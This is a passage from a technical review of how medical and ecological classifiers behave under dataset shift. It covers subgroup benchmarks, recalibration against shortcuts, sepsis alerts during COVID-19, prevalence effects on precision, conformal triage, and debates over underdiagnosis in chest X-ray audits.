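They focused on the hardest and most realistic case, in which the developer has no group labels for training or for choosing a model. Methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead in this case. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the algorithms. Balanced softmax is a form of logit adjustment, and classifier retraining is similar to DFR. MIMIC-CXR mainly has attribute imbalance, CheXpert also has class imbalance, and Living17 has attributes that don't occur in training.

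| | Waterbirds | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Living17 | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 41.7% | 68.6% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.3% | 67.5% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Balanced softmax | 74.1% | 73.8% | 67.6% | 28.6% | 64.4% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 74.7% | 67.4% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 74.6% | 68.1% | 31.1% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

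Most of the improvement came from a few datasets. On CheXpert, all five methods raised worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points, while on MIMIC-CXR none did better than ordinary training.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues split each network into its feature-producing layers and its final classifier, and rebalanced the training of each part separately. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary training.

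| | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Rebalancing the classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, ordinary training learned good enough features, but the classifier combined them poorly. Under attribute imbalance, rebalancing the classifier did not help, and learning better features from the rarer cases helped a little. Neither approach helped with unseen attributes, because a method can't give more weight to cases that are absent from the training data.

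The gain of 8.1 points may not be entirely due to removing shortcuts. Three of the four datasets that Yang and colleagues mark as having spurious correlations also have class imbalance, which balancing the classes can correct directly. On MetaShift, the one without class imbalance, ordinary training already reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.1%, and DFR and classifier retraining changed it by no more than one point.

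Methods designed to use group labels, such as group DRO, improved greatly when Yang and colleagues supplied those labels for training. Algorithms that ignore groups did not benefit.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing one of many trained models. Each rule used held-out data without group labels. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to an oracle that picks the model with the highest worst-group accuracy.

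| Choose the model with the highest | Average of six datasets | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | −15.0 | −30.9 |
| Area under the ROC curve | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Average of the accuracies on each class | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Accuracy on the worst class | −1.8 | −0.4 |

An invented example shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. Two versions of a model see the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill:

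| | Cautious model | Sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 9 | 180 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.1% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy on the worst class | 40% | 80% |
| Precision | 82% | 31% |

The cautious model has higher overall accuracy because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by nine to one. A developer using the worst-class rule would choose the sensitive model. The rule requires only the class labels the developer already has.

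The rule works less well if the worst group is a small part of an otherwise easy class. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is associated with sex, it lost 5.0 points on average. In the drain example, a model could be right about every treated patient with a collapsed lung and wrong about every untreated one, and still have 75% accuracy on that class.

The sensitive model's lower precision illustrates the other warning from Yang and colleagues. Across models, higher worst-group accuracy was strongly associated with lower worst-case precision. Worst-group accuracy measures how many members of a group the model classifies correctly, but not how many outsiders it wrongly includes. A triage tool that finds 40 more ill patients might be worth using despite 180 false alarms, but a test that leads directly to surgery would not be. A benchmark that ranks methods only by worst-group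 accuracy doesn't account for how much false alarms matter in each use.

### Recalibration in place of specialised training

If ordinarily trained models often learn good features but combine them badly, adjusting the finished model's scores might be enough. Kina and Petersen (2026) tested this in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, using the link between chest drains and collapsed lungs.

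Kina and Petersen start from the fact that ordinary training tends to calibrate a model within each group. In the table of four groups, 75% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. A drain must therefore raise a calibrated model's score, and its absence must lower it. They recalibrate both groups to the same prevalence by applying the correction for a known class mix to each group separately.

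Correcting both groups to a prevalence of 50% divides the odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for patients without one. Suppose a patient with a drain whose lung has re-expanded scores 0.60, and a patient without a drain whose lung is collapsed scores 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.67, so the patient with the collapsed lung now ranks higher. The order within each group stays the same. Any other target prevalence would give the same ranking, as long as both groups shared it.

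Kina and Petersen fitted a flexible calibration curve to each group's held-out cases, weighting the cases so that both classes counted equally. They compared this with several specialised training methods on two X-ray collections, CheXpert and SIIM-ACR. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of those without.

They measured the area under the ROC curve on two comparisons. The first was between ill patients who had a drain and healthy patients who had none, so the shortcut helped. The second was between ill patients without a drain and healthy patients who had one, so the shortcut hurt performance. An ordinarily trained DenseNet, a standard image network, scored 0.995 on the first and 0.23 on the second. After recalibration, both scores were 0.73.

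The table shows the harmonic mean of the two areas for CheXpert. This mean is low if either area is low. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are large pretrained medical models. The researchers added a small classifier to each and left the models otherwise unchanged.

| | DenseNet | MedSigLIP | MedImageInsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary training, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
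| DFR | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Recalibrating DFR as well raised its DenseNet score to 0.62, still below that of the recalibrated ordinary model. Kina and Petersen also proposed a training method that penalises differences between the groups' average scores within each class. It scored 0.76 with MedSigLIP and 0.83 with MedImageInsight. Recalibration alone did better with one of these models and slightly worse with the other. On SIIM-ACR, the recalibrated ordinary model scored highest, ahead of a method that requires doctors or annotators to mark the diseased region.

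The result agrees with SubpopBench's finding that rebalancing the classifier, but not the features, helps against spurious correlations. The DenseNet's features contained information about the disease, although its original scores on the misleading cases were worse than chance.

The evidence is still narrow because Kina and Petersen studied one shortcut and used test sets of only 100 images, with 25 for each combination of drain and disease. Each area therefore has a standard error of about 0.07 from the choice of test images alone, larger than some of the differences between methods. On CheXpert, most of the drain labels came from another classifier, and the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. Recalibration seems to have overcorrected both pretrained models, raising the area for the misleading cases to between 0.87 and 0.90 and lowering it for the helpful ones to between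 0.73 and 0.76. It also slightly worsened the models trained with the researchers' own method, for reasons they could not explain.

The method also requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance and record it for every new patient, whereas DFR needs group labels only for its retraining set. A clinic that wants probabilities as well as a ranking would have to correct each group's scores again for its own prevalence.

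## Evidence from classifiers in clinical and field use

Observing classifiers in a working hospital shows which shifts happen and how large they are, whereas in a benchmark the designers choose which populations to compare. But in a hospital several things usually change at once, and the true classes become known late or never. A prediction of two-year survival can take two years to check. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the useful alert then looks like a false alarm in the records.

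Most published evidence is retrospective, because stored cases already have labels. In a retrospective test, researchers run a finished model on these cases, which often come from another hospital. A live deployment runs the model on current cases, and people may act on its outputs.

Researchers who have labels from deployment can estimate how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the class mix. Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity in its training population, where half the cases are positive, so its accuracy is 87.5%. At a clinic with 10% prevalence, its sensitivity is 85%, its specificity is 75% and its accuracy is 76%. With the clinic's error rates and the training class mix, accuracy would be 80%, so the change in error rates lowers accuracy by 7.5 points and the change in class mix lowers it by another 4. If we change the class mix first, it accounts for 6 points and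 the error rates for 5.5, so there is no single correct split when both change.

### A sepsis model in live use

The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial system that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it retrospectively in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, using about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. At the alert threshold they studied, the model had 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity, and about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

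The low precision is partly due to prevalence. If 20% of patients had had sepsis and the error rates had stayed the same, about 33% of flagged patients would have had it. But the area under the ROC curve was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 the developer had reported. Pure label shift doesn't change this area, so the class mix alone can't explain the drop. Possible causes include patients who differed from those in the developer's data, a different definition of sepsis, and a different rule for how early a warning must come.

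The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the patient population while the model was in use. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic began, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report that the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

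A rough calculation suggests that more sepsis can't fully explain the rise in alerts. If the error rates stay fixed, the share of patients flagged must lie between the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity, which are 17% and 33% in the Michigan figures. Even a change from no sepsis at all to sepsis in every patient would therefore less than double the alert rate, but the actual rate more than doubled. The comparison is inexact because the Michigan error rates are per stay and the alert rates are per day.

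A change within the classes is more plausible. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients without sepsis and left a sicker group, many with fevers and breathing problems from COVID-19. Patients without sepsis therefore looked more like patients with it, which is a presentation shift caused by a change in hidden subclasses. Sepsis may also have become more common, but a count of alerts doesn't show how many were correct.

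### How prevalence affects medical image classifiers

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a retrospective study of what happens when developers ignore a change in prevalence. The researchers measured the damage to calibration, the decision threshold and the performance estimates from development data as the difference between development and deployment prevalence grew, across 30 medical image classification tasks.

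Their illustration of the last problem uses a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both populations:

| Per 100 patients | Development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 50 | 10 |
| Malignant and flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Benign and flagged | 5 | 9 |
| Precision | 89% | 47% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures agreement between predicted and true classes, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It is often recommended for imbalanced data because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, but here it falls even though the classifier recognises each class as well as before. A hospital that relied on the published value of 0.70 would expect better decisions than it gets.

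Godau and colleagues propose a workflow that starts with an estimate of prevalence at the deployment site. The developer uses this estimate to recalibrate the scores, configure the performance measure and set the decision rule, then validates the result on external data. Adjusting the classifier requires a good estimate of prevalence but no labelled deployment cases, and it corrects only for changes in the class mix.

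### RARE25 and the cost of rare disease

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus that can lead to cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies to look for neoplasia, meaning early cancer or the abnormal tissue that precedes it. Well under 1% of patients without abnormal tissue develop cancer in a given year.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a competition to detect neoplasia in endoscopic images. Competitors received 3,095 training images from two Dutch centres, 158 of them with neoplasia. The organisers tested the 11 final systems retrospectively on more than 26,000 hidden images from 12 centres. About 12% of these showed neoplasia, so the organisers also drew 1,000 samples with 100 healthy images for every image with neoplasia, to match the ratio they expect in routine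 surveillance.

The main measure was precision at the threshold where a system detects 90% of the neoplasia images. The winning team, IMSY, reached 32.0% on the full test set but only 3.5% at the realistic ratio. The table shows how the 32.0% would change if only the class mix changed.

| | Full test set | 100:1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy images | 23,176 | 23,176 |
| Neoplasia images | 3,232 | 232 |
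| Neoplasia images flagged | 2,909 | 209 |
| Healthy images flagged | about 6,180 | about 6,180 |
| Precision | 32.0% | 3.3% |

The calculated 3.3% is close to the 3.5% that Jaspers and colleagues report, the median of the 1,000 samples. The change in class mix therefore explains essentially the whole drop, as expected when the experimenters change nothing else. To reach 50% precision at the realistic ratio, the system would have to flag only 0.9% of healthy images instead of about 27%.

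The system still separated the two classes well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. All the teams' systems detected the more advanced lesions, but most performed poorly on very subtle ones. Detecting 90% of neoplasia requires a threshold low enough to include many subtle lesions, and thousands of healthy images also score above that threshold.

In the same competition, the University of Tokyo's system had an average area under the curve of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images, but 0.771 on a separate development set. A different class mix would not cause such a fall, and the team attributed it to differences in imaging conditions and centres. The internal results were also less reliable because there were few neoplasia images. A fifth of the training data contains about 32, so the threshold for 90% sensitivity depends on the three or four that score lowest.

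The IMSY team recalibrated its combined scores for the expected 1:100 ratio, following a later version of Godau and colleagues' workflow. This could make the probabilities more accurate, but it can't explain the team's win, because the main measure depends only on the ranking of the images, which this kind of recalibration doesn't change.

No team tried anomaly detection, which learns what healthy tissue looks like and flags whatever differs from it. Jaspers and colleagues suggest it as a "prevalence-agnostic" alternative. It would reduce the need for training examples of the rare class, but its precision would still depend on prevalence, as a classifier's does. An anomaly detector that flagged 27% of healthy images would produce as many false alarms as a classifier with the same false positive rate.

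### Setting a threshold from an outside estimate

A hospital that can't recalibrate a model may still be able to move its threshold. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, a retrospective study like RARE25, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to do this. They trained nine image classifiers to detect pneumonia in a public collection of children's chest X-rays and chose each threshold on held-out training cases. They then applied it to the collection's official test set, where 62.5% of the images show pneumonia.

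The thresholds transferred badly to the test set. The eight classifiers that started from pretrained networks detected 96% to nearly 100% of pneumonia cases but correctly cleared only 56% to 67% of normal X-rays. The researchers then set the threshold so that the share of flagged images matched an assumed prevalence. This method uses the unlabelled test images and a prevalence figure from another source. The table gives the resulting balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

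| How the threshold was set | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On held-out training cases | 0.787 |
| To match an assumed prevalence | 0.863 |
| On the test labels | 0.870 |

The last row shows the best possible result for these scores, which users could not obtain without labels. Matching the prevalence closed 92% of the gap.

Label shift doesn't change sensitivity or specificity at a fixed threshold, so it could not have caused the gap, and this result doesn't show a successful correction for it. Vangala and colleagues had chosen the original threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Under pure label shift, that threshold would still have maximised the sum, apart from sampling error.

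The evidence suggests a presentation shift among normal X-rays. A separate classifier distinguished training images from test images with an area under the curve of 0.90 for normal X-rays and 0.66 for pneumonia X-rays. The researchers couldn't identify the cause because the collection has no records of how staff acquired and selected the images. Normal images evidently scored higher in the test set than in the training data, and raising the threshold compensated for this.

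This is also why the prevalence has to come from an outside source. Estimating it from unlabelled data works only if the error rates haven't changed. Here the estimate would have included many of the extra false alarms as pneumonia cases, and a threshold based on it would have kept much of the error.

If a clinic uses a wrong prevalence figure from elsewhere, the result is false alarms or missed cases. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 patients are ill, but the clinic uses a prevalence of 40% from a specialist hospital. The rule flags 400 patients, so at least 200 are false alarms. If the clinic assumes 10% instead, the rule flags 100 patients and misses at least 100 who are ill. These errors occur even if the model ranks every ill patient above every healthy one. A regional survey may also give the wrong figure, because people who come in for an X-ray are more likely to be ill than the general population.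 Vangala and colleagues therefore don't recommend the rule for general use.

### Patients released without review

Some hospitals want a model to clear low-risk patients so that doctors can concentrate on the rest. In conformal triage, the model produces a prediction set for each patient. If the set contains only "no event", the system releases the patient without review. If the set contains only "event", the system flags the patient as urgent. All other patients get ordinary review.

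Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined such a system retrospectively in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They applied models trained on one group of lung cancer patients to another group with a lower death rate, in which 28 of 123 patients (22.8%) died within 24 months. They repeatedly split these 123 patients into three parts, using 31 to correct the scores for prevalence, 31 to set the conformal threshold and 61 to see who would be released. The correction added a constant to every patient's log-odds, as the formula for a known class mix does, but the researchers chose the constant using actual outcomes.

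One model used clinical information and the other used scan measurements. The target was for 90% of prediction sets to contain the true outcome.

| | Clinical model: patients reviewed | Clinical model: deaths released | Scan model: patients reviewed | Scan model: deaths released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, original scores | 100% | 0% | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Single threshold, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% | 47.8% | 41.0% |
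| Separate threshold for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Method that assumes label shift | 100% | 0% | 8.0% | 84.5% |

"Deaths released" means the share of deaths within 24 months in which the system would have released the patient without review. For the clinical model, the correction more than halved the number of reviews, but the system would have released 39% of the patients who died. Overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, so a hospital that monitored only coverage and workload would have considered the correction an improvement.

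Overall coverage can be high even when coverage is low for the patients who die, because they are the minority. Among 1,000 patients, 90% coverage allows 100 errors. About 228 of the patients die, and all 100 errors could be among them, so the 90% guarantee ensures only 56% coverage for that group.

Both before and after prevalence correction, the scan model released about 41% of the patients who died, so the correction was not always the cause of such releases. The method that assumes label shift did much worse with that model, but the audit doesn't show whether the assumption was false or the shift was poorly estimated.

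Separate thresholds protected the patients who died mainly by sending almost everyone to review. At 90% coverage, a finite threshold for deaths requires at least nine deaths in the calibration data. A random 31 patients include only about seven on average, and with fewer than nine the system can't release anyone. Using 61 patients for calibration nearly always provided at least nine deaths, but the system still sent 85% of patients to review. With 9 to 18 deaths, the threshold is set by whichever of those patients had the lowest predicted risk of death, so one unusual patient can prevent most releases.

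The audit is a warning about how a correction can affect individual patients, but its percentages may not apply elsewhere because all 200 random divisions reused the same 123 people. The researchers also excluded patients with incomplete data, including those whose follow-up ended before 24 months without a recorded death.

### Identifying the type of shift

In the sepsis and pneumonia examples, correcting for a new class mix would have addressed the wrong problem. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a way to tell, without deployment labels, whether prevalence shift, covariate shift or both have occurred. Their "covariate shift" includes changes in scanners and in the share of women. When such changes also alter how cases within a class look, as they often do, they are presentation shifts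 in the sense used here.

The method compares new images with a labelled reference set, using both the classifier's output probabilities and general image features from a network trained without labels. The output probabilities are sensitive to disease prevalence but can miss changes unrelated to the disease. On chest X-rays, comparing these probabilities detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women. The general features detect such changes better.

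If either comparison finds a difference, the method continues as follows:

1. Estimate prevalence in the new images with a method that assumes label shift.
2. Resample the reference set to match that prevalence.
3. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ significantly, report a prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, check the classifier's outputs. If these differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report a covariate shift alone.

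The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. The images came from real hospitals and scanners, but the researchers created every shift by resampling. With 500 images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of shifts in scanner or site. With 1,000 images, it identified 95% of prevalence shifts.

Accuracy was lower for mixed shifts. With 1,000 images, it averaged 85%, ranging from 100% for changes in site and prevalence in the retinal photographs to 75% for changes in sex and prevalence in one X-ray collection. In a shorter conference version, Roschewitz and colleagues report 75% for mixed shifts with 500 images, compared with 91% for prevalence shifts. Mixed shifts are probably common in hospitals, so the lower figures are more relevant.

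The method is still subject to the limits on what can be learned from unlabelled data, because its first step assumes label shift. In the earlier example, sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. Suppose a new scanner is the cause. Prevalence is still 20%, but the method estimates 15%. A reference set resampled to 15% prevalence has the same flag rate as the new data, so the outputs, which differed before resampling, now match. The image features still differ because of the scanner, so the method reports a mixed shift although prevalence hasn't changed. With full scores instead of yes-or-no results, the outputs may still differ after resampling, but the method can still give the wrong answer when a change in the scores resembles a change in prevalence.

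With small samples, the method can make the opposite mistake. If a scanner has changed but the difference in features isn't statistically significant, the method can attribute the whole shift to prevalence. It also doesn't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients. False alarms stayed near the intended 5% except on the mammograms, where they were somewhat more frequent. The result is best used to decide what to investigate, such as equipment records or a sample of confirmed diagnoses, before applying a correction.

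### Wildlife cameras

Ecologists use automatic cameras to photograph passing animals and classifiers to identify the species. The class mix differs greatly between locations, since one camera may face a deer trail and another a stream. The pictures also look different, because each camera has a fixed background, angle and lighting.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested how well classifiers transfer to new locations, using stored photographs from 20 locations in the American Southwest. The error rate was 19% on new photographs from the training locations and 41% on photographs from unfamiliar locations. When the researchers cropped each photograph to the animal, the rates fell to 8% and 20%.

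Cropping therefore reduced the gap between familiar and unfamiliar locations from 22 points to about 11, although it did not change which species appeared at each location. The class mix alone can't explain this reduction, so backgrounds and the difficulty of finding a small animal in a large picture must have contributed to the original gap. The remaining 11 points could come from the class mix, from differences in lighting and angle, or from both. The effect of the class mix in the full photographs could have exceeded 11 points, because a change in class mix does less damage when the classification task is easier, as it is after cropping.

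With labels from the new locations, researchers could calculate the error rate for each species there and average these rates using the species mix from the old locations. Any remaining gap between this average and the error rate at the old locations would come from changes in how the animals and their surroundings look.

Ecologists often want the class mix itself, because it indicates which species use a site and how often. The confusion-matrix estimator seems well suited to estimating it, but requires the error rates for each species to be the same at every camera. If a classifier recognises 90% of coyotes at the training locations but only 60% at a new one, and never mistakes another animal for a coyote, the corrected share of coyotes will be a third too low. Labelling a sample of photographs from the new camera would reveal the lower recognition rate.

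## Audits of error rates by population group

A classifier's overall error rates can hide large differences between groups of people. To audit for these differences, researchers take labelled test cases, apply one threshold to everyone, and calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each group. Researchers often disagree about what a gap between groups means.

### How to read a gap

If a model misses 10% of ill patients in one group and 20% in another, the difference may be due to chance. With only 50 ill patients in the second group, the 95% margin of error on its miss rate is about 11 percentage points. Several X-rays of one patient carry less information than the same number from different patients, so *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), an audit of chest X-ray models, calculates its margins by resampling patients rather than individual X-rays.

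Confirmed labels are expensive, but unlabelled cases can make an audit more precise. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) compares how well a model detects an enlarged heart in men and in women, using 500 X-rays labelled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabelled ones. Its method reduced the variance of the estimated sensitivity gap by 61%, about as much as two and a half times as many labels would have.

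If a gap in miss rates between groups is too large to be due to chance, their false alarm rates help to explain it. When the group with the higher miss rate also has a higher false alarm rate, the model is worse at separating ill from healthy patients in that group. When its false alarm rate is lower, the model may separate them equally well, with the shared threshold acting as a stricter one for that group. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is lower when the separation is worse but can be about the same when only the effective threshold differs.

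### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

Much of the debate centres on an audit of chest X-ray models by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained a standard image network on each of three public collections from US hospitals, and then on all three together. They trained each model five times from different random starts and averaged the results.

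| Training data | Images | Test images | Average area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 371,858 | 36,421 | 0.834 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 223,648 | 22,274 | 0.805 |
| ChestX-ray14 (Bethesda) | 112,120 | 6,373 | 0.835 |
| All three | 707,626 | 65,068 | 0.859 |

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues audited predictions of the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the diseases on the collection's list. A false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy. The researchers call the share of ill patients misclassified this way the underdiagnosis rate, which is the miss rate for disease in general. They used a single threshold for all patients.

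On MIMIC-CXR, the miss rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. Women and younger patients also had higher miss rates on CheXpert and on the combined data. On ChestX-ray14, the miss rate was highest for men and patients over 80. The researchers suggest that small numbers may partly explain this, and they note that the hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

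In nearly every comparison, groups with more misses had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were selectively calling ill people in these groups healthy, because a model that was just less reliable for a group would make more errors of both kinds. However, precision was often higher for the groups with more misses. When the model called a patient healthy, it was more often right for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. The researchers attributed this to prevalence, since fewer young patients were ill.

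### Whether prevalence can explain the gap

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the study's design could not show whether the models were biased. The groups differed in age and disease prevalence, and some groups' labels might have been less accurate. In CheXpert, 7% of White women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of Black women under 40. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that a single threshold should be expected to produce unequal error rates across such different groups.

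Under label shift, a model that cannot tell the groups apart has the same miss rate in each, so a difference in prevalence alone does not explain the gap. Two other mechanisms could link prevalence to it.

One possible reason for a higher miss rate among young ill patients is that "ill" covers many conditions. If young patients more often have the ones that are hard to see, the model will miss more of them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their models missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs, so the mix of diseases does affect the miss rate.

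The other is that the network can often infer a patient's age, sex or race from the X-ray and learn how common disease is in each group. If an ambiguous X-ray is ten times as probable in a healthy patient as in an ill one, the CheXpert figures give a probability of disease of 57% for a White woman over 40 and 27% for a Black woman under 40. A model with a threshold of 50% would flag only the first woman. Its probabilities would be correct for both, but it would miss a larger share of the ill patients in the younger group.

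In the original audit, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal miss rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because an ill patient is no better off for belonging to a group in which the disease is rare. So part of the disagreement is about values, since a common risk threshold treats patients with the same probability of illness alike, while equal miss rates give ill patients in every group the same chance of detection.

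*Nature Medicine*, which published the audit, also published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022), and a reply to both critiques.

### Label bias and selection

Bernhardt and colleagues' other main objection is that the labels may be wrong. If doctors underdiagnose a group, they record some of its ill patients as healthy. The researchers they criticized had split each collection at random into training and test data, so both parts contained the same kind of errors.

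Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are ill. Doctors diagnose all the ill patients in the first group but only 100 in the second. The table compares two models on the second group.

| | Model that finds every ill patient | Model that copies the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| True miss rate | 0% | 50% |
| Miss rate according to the records | 0% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate according to the records | 11% | 0% |

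Neither model has any recorded errors in the first group, so an audit based on the records would report a gap in error rates between groups for the accurate model but not for the biased one.

This example doesn't reproduce the pattern in the X-ray audit, where the under-served groups had more recorded misses and fewer recorded false alarms. To produce that pattern, a model must also miss patients whom doctors did diagnose. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call this bias amplification. It could happen if a network recognises a group and learns that its members seldom have a recorded disease. But the network would learn the same thing if the group really were healthier, and the records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

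The labels are imperfect. Software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had checked the software's accuracy in each group. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists' own labels in which the software's F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports evidence against label errors as a main cause of gaps between groups. Disagreement between radiologists was generally low and similar across groups, with a larger difference by age. This makes it less likely that random labelling errors are concentrated in one group, but the radiologists could still share a bias and agree on the same wrong label. The paper also reports an 8.7-point difference between racial groups in the area under the precision–recall curve. This measure depends on prevalence, and an enlarged heart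 was recorded in 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients, so some of the gap would appear even if the model recognised the condition equally well in both groups.

Selection can also create or hide a gap in error rates between groups. MIMIC-CXR has data on race and insurance only for patients who were admitted to intensive care, so the audit by race left out about 100,000 X-rays from people who had only visited the emergency department. If the model's errors follow a different pattern in those patients, the audit would not detect it.

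### Retesting on comparable patients

The critics, Glocker, Jones and colleagues, tested their explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They trained similar models on 127,118 CheXpert scans and 183,207 MIMIC-CXR scans from White, Asian and Black patients. They then resampled the test sets so that the three groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease prevalence.

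The table shows the share of ill patients the models missed. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Any disease, CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Any disease, MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Any disease, MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert, original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
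| Pleural effusion, CheXpert, resampled | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR, original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 15% | 18% | 20% |

For disease in general, the gap between Black and White patients disappeared on CheXpert and shrank from 6 points to 1 on MIMIC-CXR. The change must come from which ill patients were in the sample, not from equalising the share of ill patients, because drawing ill patients at random doesn't change the proportion of them a model misses on average. Age is a likely reason, since the Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the others. A change in the mix of diseases may also have contributed.

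The result suggests that the models performed similarly on Black and White patients of similar age. The problem remains for young patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, an audit of a newer model on MIMIC-CXR, found a gap of around 20 percentage points between the miss rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. And if a hospital's Black patients are younger than its White patients, its model will still miss a larger share of the Black patients who are ill.

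The gap for pleural effusion remained after resampling, but it differed between the two datasets. On resampled CheXpert data, the area under the ROC curve was 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for Asian patients, so the model was somewhat worse at recognising the condition in Black patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the area was 0.90 for Black patients, slightly higher than for the other groups. Black patients had more missed cases but fewer false alarms, 16% compared with 22% in the other groups. This gap came mainly from using the same threshold for all groups. Glocker and colleagues did not identify the cause of either gap, and they note that resampling cannot correct wrong labels.

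### Which gaps to expect

The X-ray dispute illustrates a general problem. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out which gaps would appear even if a model made the best possible predictions from unlimited, representative data. These gaps depend on how the groups differ and on whether the model can use group membership.

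| Difference between groups | Best model without group membership | Best model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibrated in each group, unequal error rates | Calibrated in each group, unequal error rates |
| Label shift | Equal error rates, not calibrated in each group | Calibrated in each group, unequal error rates |
| Presentation shift | In general neither | Calibrated in each group, unequal error rates |

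In most of these cases, a gap in error rates therefore doesn't prove that the model is faulty. Error rates are guaranteed to be equal only under label shift, and only if the model can't use group membership. Leaving race out of the inputs may not prevent the model from using it. Pfohl and colleagues show that if the images reveal the group, the best model without group data behaves like the best model with it.

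The covariate-shift row is the least intuitive. Suppose a model sorts X-rays into three types, and each type has the same probability of illness in both groups. Doctors follow up every patient whose probability of illness is at least 30%.

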